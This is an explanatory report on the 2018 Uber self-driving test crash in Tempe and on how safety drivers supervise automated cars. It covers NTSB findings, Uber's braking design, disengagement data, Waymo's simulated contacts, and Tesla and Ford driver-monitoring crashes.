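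The software predicted an object's path from a goal and a tracking history, which was the series of places where the sensors had already detected the object. The goal depended on the type of object, so the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. An unknown object had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

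Herzberg was walking across the road, and the software could have detected this from a few successive positions, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It did not predict that she would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

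The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and a single correct classification might not have been enough. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

### One second without braking or an alert

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The second limit is on jerk, which measures how abruptly the brakes come on. When the software recognised an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second of "action suppression" while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

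Uber told investigators that it had done this because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable, because other drivers may run into a car that brakes unexpectedly. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's automated test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These figures do not separate out the crashes that followed needless braking.

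After the second was up, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed if doing so could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex to the investigation, the operator was the primary safeguard in an emergency, but the car gave no sign that one had begun. Uber expected its operators to recognise emergencies themselves, and to intervene only if a collision was actually imminent, not if the software had merely misjudged the situation.

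When the alert did sound, the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg, too close for Vasquez to use it as a takeover request. Even the shortest mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis was more than three times as long as she had left. She turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, too soon for the sound to have prompted her, so she was more likely reacting to what she saw when she looked up.

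Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car issued a takeover request, alerting the safety driver that the automation was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds later, close to the average response time in experiments. She logged the event on a tablet and switched the automation back on 10 seconds after that.

If she had needed the same 3 seconds on Mill Avenue, an alert about 4.1 seconds before impact would have let her stop in time, because full braking from that speed takes the distance the car would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. The sensors had detected Herzberg by then, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it had no basis for an earlier alert.

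### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez throughout her 39 minutes on public roads. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

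In about the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of the glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

The evidence of where she was looking is stronger than the evidence of what she was looking at. Before the drive, the camera recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it low in the console, out of the camera's view. Records from a streaming service show a television programme playing on her account from 9.16 to 9.59 pm, which covers the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her visually. But the streaming records don't show whether she was watching the programme or only listening to it, which was later disputed in the criminal case.

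Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it since switching the automation back on 19 minutes before the crash, and that it had displayed nothing that required her input.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The range reflects uncertainty about when the operator would first have seen her. The car was still in a bend when the radar detected her, and drivers in bends don't usually look beyond their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. The NTSB calculated that an operator could still have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within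 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection.

These limits seem conservative. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's full 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. At 0.92 g, the average deceleration that police calculated for this car on this road, it needs about 22 metres to stop from 45 mph. That leaves 52 of the 74 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking.

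Herzberg's visibility is harder to establish. She appears in the video from the car's forward cameras only about 2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB considers the recording much darker than the real scene. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle. The officer driving could see the one with the bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. That distance is a best case, because the driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there.

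The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react, but an operator who had seen Herzberg might still not have braked. Many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track saw the obstacle but waited for the car to avoid it. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. She and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, so even a watchful operator might have waited for the car to react.

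### What the car's own brakes could have done

Fortune (2019) reported that the car's automated braking had been disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report describes two separate decisions. Uber restricted its own software's emergency braking because of false alarms and switched off Volvo's factory-fitted safety systems for other reasons.

Every XC90 of that model year came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked only when a person, rather than Uber's software, was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded Volvo's equipment as incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies. The brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

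Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the crash with its own systems switched on, changing Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. With no action by the driver, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way in 17 variants and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

This doesn't mean that Volvo's system had an 85 per cent chance of saving her. Volvo was testing its own product, it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the variants were not a random sample of what might have happened. The car was also doing nearly 44 mph, just above the 43 mph maximum for which its pedestrian braking was designed. Independent tests do support Volvo's results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle,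 and the car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

Warning the operator would have been less useful than braking automatically. An operator warned 2.5 seconds before impact would have had to start braking within about 1.4 seconds to stop in time. Vasquez had taken 3 seconds to respond to the alert earlier in the trip.

Uber's own software could have made a difference too. When it recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second). Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping within that distance takes a deceleration of

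a = v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s², or about 0.85 g

The exact distance is uncertain, but stopping in time would have required braking at about 0.8 to 0.9 g. That is more than the software's limit of 0.71 g but within the 0.92 g that the road and the car allowed. The calculation leaves out the time brakes take to build up pressure. Even at 0.92 g, the car would have stopped only about 1.6 metres short of Herzberg, so a delay of a tenth of a second would have caused a collision.

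Braking could still have made that collision much slower. The table gives rough estimates of the car's speed at the point of impact if it had started braking as soon as it detected the emergency.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None, as happened | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| Same limit on braking, with the jerk limit Uber adopted later | About 23 mph |
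| 0.92 g after a quarter-second delay | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Stops just short |

Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough on its own. Under Uber's original jerk limit, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, which is longer than the time left. These estimates leave out the extra time a slower car would have given Herzberg to walk clear, so they may understate the benefit of braking.

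Uber's design therefore relied on a person during the one second when automatic braking could still have changed the outcome. An operator who first learned of the danger at the start of that second could not have matched immediate automatic braking, because people need most of a second to start braking.

### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and monitored the road. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, watched the car's planned path and made notes on anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and with one operator per car it could run more cars.

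The NTSB accepts that the tablet made the work easier, but points out that the remaining operator now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The second operator had also been a safeguard, who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Vasquez probably wouldn't have looked at a phone for a third of the trip with a colleague beside her, although a colleague busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg either.

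Uber could have checked on its operators through the cabin cameras, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. Spot checks usually followed a report that somebody had broken a rule. The company still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its policy made this a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Because checks were rare, more operators may well have used phones without being caught.

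Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Nobody had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures attention to the road.

Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager. Uber knew that people might step into the road, but its software was not designed to account for them. It left this hazard to the operators, whom it trained with motorised dummies on a closed course. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

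### The official causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group:

- inadequate safety risk assessment procedures
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency

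It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

Blood tests found a high level of methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which can severely affect perception and judgment. Investigators could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake. At the time of the crash, Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, and it still required neither when the NTSB reported 20 months later.

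The NTSB addressed the braking design in separate findings rather than naming it among these causes. It found that the design increased the risks of testing on public roads, as did switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. Under its own rules, the NTSB investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign fault or liability, so the order of the causes can be misleading about blame.

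In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and blamed complacency by both Uber and the driver. He thought Uber had removed the second person because the testing seemed to be going so well.

### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. If the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new cabin camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

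Uber also changed its software, which now kept an object's tracking history when the classification changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Within nine months, engineers had also moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and emergency braking could stay on. This resolved the incompatibility that had justified switching them off.

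Uber re-ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual case, because Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they made the changes.

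The lower speed may have mattered as much as any of these changes. At 25 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in 1.2 seconds. With the new jerk limit and the old braking limit, it needs about 11 metres to stop. Even if the software had detected the danger as late as it did in Tempe, it could have stopped the car without the operator's help.

Uber said it had seen no increase in false alarms at 25 mph since removing the one-second wait. It had not tested whether they would increase at 45 mph, where needless hard braking is more dangerous.

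### Prosecuting the operator but not the company

The crash happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. To avoid a conflict of interest, they referred the case to Yavapai County, according to Jones Day (2019), a law firm. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney returned the case to Maricopa, writing in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Her office did not explain its reasons. According to Fortune, the office suggested that police investigate Vasquez further. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

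Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence is an undesignated felony, which the court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completes her probation (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

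The safety driver's lawyers disputed the official account of what she had been doing. They said that the television programme was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her right knee, which had a messaging program used by Uber employees. If they are right, she was looking away from the road for a work task and may have been listening to the programme but not watching it.

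This account is hard to reconcile with her first statement to investigators, that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the tablet. It also differs from the NTSB's conclusion that her personal phone was in the console. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these versions. If the defence account were true, Uber would bear more of the responsibility, because an employer should not distract the person it relies on to prevent crashes. In either case, she was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

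At the sentencing, a defence lawyer argued that after Uber put Vasquez in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

The defence was describing what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

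Much about the Tempe crash fits this description. Uber's engineers chose to suppress braking without alerting the driver, and its managers removed the second operator and rarely checked the video. Only Vasquez was convicted. She failed to do a job that required watching a system for hours when it seldom needed help, which research on monitoring had long shown people do badly.

One objection to Elish's argument is that Vasquez broke a clear rule. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had trained her. She could also have taken control at any moment by braking or steering, so she did not lack control in the way Elish's argument requires. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and poor knowledge of the system as factors, and found no evidence that she was impaired. An operator who had watched the road and still reacted too late would be a much better example of a moral crumple zone.

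That reply is persuasive about Vasquez but does little to excuse Uber. The company had caught 18 operators breaking the same rule within a year, so it had good reason to expect that others would. Because its main safeguard was an operator who always obeyed the rules, Uber needed a way to make sure operators did, and it could have used its cameras for this. Even if Vasquez is responsible for looking away, Uber can also be responsible for making the outcome depend so heavily on her attention.

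### The limits of one case

The Tempe crash showed that a trained, rested and experienced safety driver can fail completely, even with clear rules and the threat of dismissal. It also showed that a test car can reach a collision without either its software or its operator braking. Experiments with volunteers could not have established either point about a working test programme.

The crash is weaker evidence about complacency. The NTSB calls prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of complacency, but people also use phones while driving ordinary cars, and nobody can know how Vasquez would have behaved in one. Automation clearly made longer distraction possible, since a driver who looked down for 26.5 seconds in an ordinary car would very probably have left the lane.

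A single crash isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. Fifty thousand laps of an 11.2-mile loop come to about 560,000 miles, but dividing one death by that distance would be misleading, since the route attracts attention only because somebody died there. Uber's list of 37 other incidents leaves out takeovers that ended without a collision. In one listed incident, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

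Researchers also can't tell from the crash how much a second operator would have helped, because Uber changed the staffing, the tablet and the operators' duties together. To compare one operator with two, or to estimate how often operators catch the software's mistakes, they need records from many cars that include successful interventions.

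## Safety drivers and supervised cars on public roads

Safety drivers prevent collisions. In 2019, safety drivers in Waymo's cars around Phoenix, Arizona, took over 27 times when, according to the company's simulations, the car would otherwise have hit something or been hit. The evidence on ordinary drivers who supervise their own cars is less encouraging, but much of it comes from crash investigations, which can't show how often supervision works.

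### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test automated cars on public roads in California must report their disengagements annually and any accident within ten business days. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counted 5,326 entries in the disengagement database for September 2014 to January 2017, most of which did not lead to an accident. In 2016, nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements and no resulting accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. A later analysis by Boggs and colleagues, summarised in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, covered 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes.

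Disengagements greatly outnumber crashes, but most disengagements are not emergencies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well safety drivers perform. A safety driver may take over to avoid a cyclist, to get through roadworks or because the ride is uncomfortable.

The rates also vary too much between companies to compare. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove 635,868 miles in California in 2016, more than 95 per cent of all the test miles. It reported 124 disengagements, about one every 5,100 miles. By subtraction, the other eight companies had 2,454 disengagements in at most about 33,500 miles, or at least one every 14 miles.

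Better software probably explains part of this gap, but companies also drove on different roads and had different rules about what to report. Google listed a driver's takeover only if safe operation had required it. Tesla stated in its first report that it had no disengagements, and it gave no other data.

*Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò et al., 2018) examined how often disengagements occurred and how far cars travelled between them. Trends in these figures can help engineers find recurring faults. But a company's disengagement rate may also fall because it has moved to easier roads or become stricter about what it counts as a disengagement.

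The reports also leave out lapses of attention that have no consequences. If a safety driver looks at a phone for half a minute while the car drives correctly, there is no disengagement to report. The Tempe operator's longest look down, on her first lap, would not have appeared in such a report.

### Why the reported reaction times are so short

Early versions of California's annual report also required companies to state how long drivers took to take manual control, as *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the times from the first reporting period, September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact figures, while other companies gave upper limits, such as "less than 1 second".

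| Takeovers after a system failure | Google | Mercedes-Benz |
|---|---|---|
| Number timed | 165 | 487 |
| Mean | 0.83 s | 0.84 s |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 s | 0.90 s |
| Estimated time by which 99 per cent had taken over | about 2.7 s | about 4.4 s |

The last row is an illustration based on a log-normal curve, like the one fitted earlier to Gold's simulator data. It shows that two companies with almost the same mean could need quite different time budgets.

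The means are less than a third of the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found in experiments. One reason is that the drivers had no other task, and their employers told them to watch the road and take over whenever they felt it necessary. Google told the state that its drivers had formal training, which included a rain simulator and a traffic circle.

Frequent practice doesn't seem to be the main reason the drivers reacted quickly, though it could also have helped. Mercedes-Benz had about one disengagement per mile, so its drivers could expect another at any moment. Google's drivers were just as quick on average, with about one disengagement every 900 miles.

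The times also depend on how companies measured them. The state's definition runs from the alert until the driver "assumed manual control", which could mean taking hold of the wheel rather than deliberately steering or braking. Dixit and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out perception time. A driver who has to notice a hazard without an alert would therefore need longer than these figures suggest.

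Of the 652 timed system failures, 639 happened on streets rather than motorways, and the companies supplied the figures themselves. The figures are reasonable evidence that an attentive professional can respond to an alert within about a second in town, but they do not show how quickly a car owner who is reading on a motorway would respond. Safety drivers can also take longer. The Tempe operator took 3 seconds to respond to a takeover request earlier in her trip.

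Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as a company's cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. The correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so distance accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either company's times. The software, routes and staff may also have changed over the same period.

Their other evidence about trust has a similar weakness. In months when the automation disengaged itself more often per mile, drivers also took over on their own initiative more often (correlation 0.73). Failures could have made drivers less trusting, but poor software would produce more of both kinds of disengagement even if drivers' trust never changed.

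### Collisions that safety drivers prevented

Finding out whether a takeover prevented a crash requires estimating what the car would have done without it. Google did this for the 69 takeovers by drivers in its first report and concluded that 13 of them had prevented a collision, or about one for every 32,600 miles of automated driving. Taking over did not always prevent a collision. Google's cars had nine accidents in the same period, two of them moments after the driver switched to manual control.

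*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses a more detailed version of this method. It covers all 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with safety drivers in its Phoenix service area in 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph (72 km/h). It also covers 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

For each disengagement, the researchers simulated what the software would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. They gave it the car's position and speed just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. They used the software version that was running on the car that day, so later improvements could not affect the result. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they ran a second simulation in which that road user could also react.

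The second simulation matters because people respond to what the car does. Suppose the automation slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never has to brake. If the simulated car slowed but the car behind continued on its recorded path, the simulation would show a collision that an ordinary driver would probably have avoided.

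In 27 cases, the simulation still predicted contact. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In two of the actual contacts, the safety driver had taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse result without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version of those two, for a total of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

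| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 14 | 1 |
| Vehicles on crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Waymo hits a vehicle that cut in and braked | 0 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the Waymo | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary Waymo | 1 | 2 |

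Safety drivers made the most difference at junctions and when vehicles changed lanes. In one simulated case, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The automation braked from 44 to 31 mph, but the truck still struck the side of the Waymo. In four others, the Waymo was slowing to turn right when a car tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, whereas the software would have turned into the other car's path. A safety driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

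With safety drivers on board, the cars had 19 contacts in total. By this method they would have had 46 without the drivers, who therefore prevented nearly 60 per cent of the expected contacts. Most of the prevented contacts would have been minor. Five of the simulated outcomes were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and Waymo expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

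It is harder to say how often safety drivers fail when they are needed. If none of the 19 actual contacts was a missed chance to intervene, safety drivers succeeded all 27 times they were needed. Even then, their failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That assumption may not hold, because in one of the actual contacts another driver ran a red light, and a quicker response by the safety driver might have prevented the contact.

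The 27 cases work out at one every 226,000 miles. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, a full-time safety driver would meet one about every four and a half years. Disengagements in general were much more frequent. Schwall and colleagues count every switch to manual driving, including routine ones, and found simulated contact after fewer than 1 in 1,000. So there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or about one every nine hours at the same average speed. Waymo's safety drivers therefore got regular practice at taking the wheel but almost none at preventing a crash.

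Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations have limits. Real people differ in how fast they brake, but the model gave each road user a single response to a given situation. The model is also Waymo's own, so the results are hard for outsiders to check. Another Waymo document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), says that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to judge whether a car is ready.

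Driving without anyone at the wheel would test the prediction directly, but Waymo's 65,000 miles of such driving were too few. The predicted rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles implies about half a contact over that distance. The one contact that occurred, when another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, is compatible with a wide range of rates. In early 2020, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, but only 5 to 10 per cent of them had no safety driver.

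### Why Google stopped relying on ordinary drivers

Google first planned a system that ordinary motorists would supervise. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial that led the company to change this plan. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent automated Lexus cars to employees who did not work on the project. On their commutes, they drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the automation for the rest of the freeway drive.

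Google told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew that a camera was recording them. Over the following weeks, they reported less stressful and less tiring commutes, but they broke their promise to pay attention. One man travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat to charge his phone.

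*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Arab News, 2017) describes videos of people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). Waymo dated the videos to 2013, so the trials may have continued into that year. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the napping incident. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said.

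Waymo considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but concluded that getting bored or tired people to pay attention was probably as hard as building a car that needed no driver. In explaining its decision, the company cites research at Virginia Tech in which drivers needed 5 to 8 seconds to regain control safely, and a federal study in which some took up to 17 seconds.

The trial is useful because it recorded people's behaviour on their own commutes for weeks, far longer than a typical simulator session. The participants chose their own distractions instead of being given a quiz or a film to watch. They looked away despite the camera and the signed promise, which suggests that people without those safeguards could easily do the same.

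But Waymo gives only striking examples in its account. It doesn't say how many people took part, how far they drove or how often they looked away, so a rate can't be calculated. Without recordings of the same people driving manually, no one can tell how much of their distraction was due to automation. Waymo also had a commercial reason to tell the story, since by 2015 it was promoting cars that needed no driver. On the other hand, it had previously seen motorway automation as a quick way into the market, so the decision probably delayed its first product.

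Google had asked the volunteers to supervise constantly, as a Level 2 driver must, but Krafcik used the result to argue against Level 3 systems, which call the driver back with an alert. This difference affects what the trial can show about Level 3. Napping is dangerous at either level, but looking at a phone, which breaks the rules at Level 2, can be compatible with the driver's role at Level 3.

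### Autopilot crashes in Williston and Culver City

Other companies did sell motorway automation that ordinary drivers had to supervise. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot hit a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

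The Tesla driver had not braked or steered before the collision with the truck. Automotive Fleet's *Driver in Tesla Autopilot Crash Ignored Vehicle Warnings* (2017) reports that the car had warned him seven times in about 40 minutes to put his hands back on the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB added that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

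The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also investigated. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007* reports that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake. NHTSA closed the investigation but stated that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

A less serious crash shows more clearly how Autopilot checked on its driver. On 22 January 2018, a Model S hit a parked fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph (50 km/h), but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last 15 seconds from the car's data.

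| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 to 4 s | The Tesla follows another vehicle at 21 mph |
| 4 to 3 s | The vehicle ahead moves to the right, revealing the fire truck |
| Last 3 s | With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla speeds up towards its set speed of 80 mph |
| 0.49 s | The car detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
| 0 s | Impact at 30.9 mph, with no braking or steering by the driver |

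The warning came far too late. Assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the driver would have had roughly 2 to 3 seconds to start braking hard after the fire truck came into view, if he had been watching the road. He told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone or similar device. His phone records ruled out a call or text but could not show whether he was using an app.

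Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the turning force he applied to the steering wheel. At motorway speeds, the car displayed a reminder if it detected no force for 3 minutes while following another vehicle, or for 2 minutes with no vehicle ahead. It sounded an alert 15 seconds after the reminder and another 10 seconds later. After 5 more seconds, it sounded a third alert and began to slow to a stop. A driver following another vehicle at 65 mph could therefore take both hands off the wheel for 3.8 miles (6.1 km) before the car began to slow.

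The limits were even looser between 8 and 25 mph, when the car allowed 10 minutes before the first reminder. The car detected no torque from the driver in the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds of the trip, but it gave no reminder because it had slowed below 25 mph in traffic. Tesla later reduced the low-speed limit to 2 minutes.

Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds, less than 5 per cent of that time. He may have held the wheel for longer, since he said he had been touching it lightly with his hand resting on his knee. More fundamentally, torque on the steering wheel does not show where a driver is looking. Any detected torque also reset the reminder timer, so a distracted driver could avoid reminders by occasionally nudging the wheel.

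After Williston, the NTSB had called torque a poor substitute for measuring attention and asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to develop better ways to detect a driver's engagement. By August 2019, Tesla was the only one that had not responded. The NTSB had called Autopilot's design a contributing factor in Williston, but in the Culver City report it listed the design as part of the probable cause.

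The NTSB also investigated a crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Tesla hit a crash attenuator, a barrier designed to absorb impacts (NTSB, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020). A crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla Model 3 collided with a truck at an intersection, and one person died (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020).

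These investigations can establish what a driver did before a crash, but not how dangerous supervised driving is. Investigators don't hear about the many drivers who looked up in time. Measuring the danger would require a crash rate per mile driven with the system on and a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads without automation, because inattentive people hit stationary vehicles in ordinary cars too.

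### Cameras that monitor attention

A camera aimed at the driver's face can measure attention more directly than a steering sensor. Software locates the head and eyes and estimates which way the driver is facing or looking. If the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set time, the car gives a warning. Some systems also check for sleepiness by looking for closed eyes or drooping eyelids.

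A short time limit would produce warnings when a driver checks a mirror or looks over a shoulder before changing lanes, which is good driving, but a longer one allows dangerous glances. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver who looks down for 3 seconds covers about 94 metres without seeing the road. A system that responded only to single glances of at least 3 seconds would have missed 16 of the Tempe operator's 23 downward looks in the last three minutes. Designers can reduce this problem by having the system add up short glances over a longer period.

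A camera also can't detect whether a driver understands what they are looking at. On the Swedish test track, reminders got drivers to look at the road more, but many still hit the obstacle.

Monitoring matters even more in cars that allow hands-free driving, since the driver may not be holding the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, crashed into stationary vehicles at highway speeds in early 2024.

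The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, when a Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E killed the drivers of a stationary Hyundai Elantra and a Toyota Prius when it hit their cars. According to CNN (2026), neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicles in either crash.

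The NTSB adopted its findings on 31 March 2026. It concluded that the San Antonio driver did not respond because they were distracted, probably by the car's navigation system, and that the distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia it again found overreliance, along with alcohol, speeding and probable phone use. Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's monitoring system "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". The system had failed to detect some glances away from the road.

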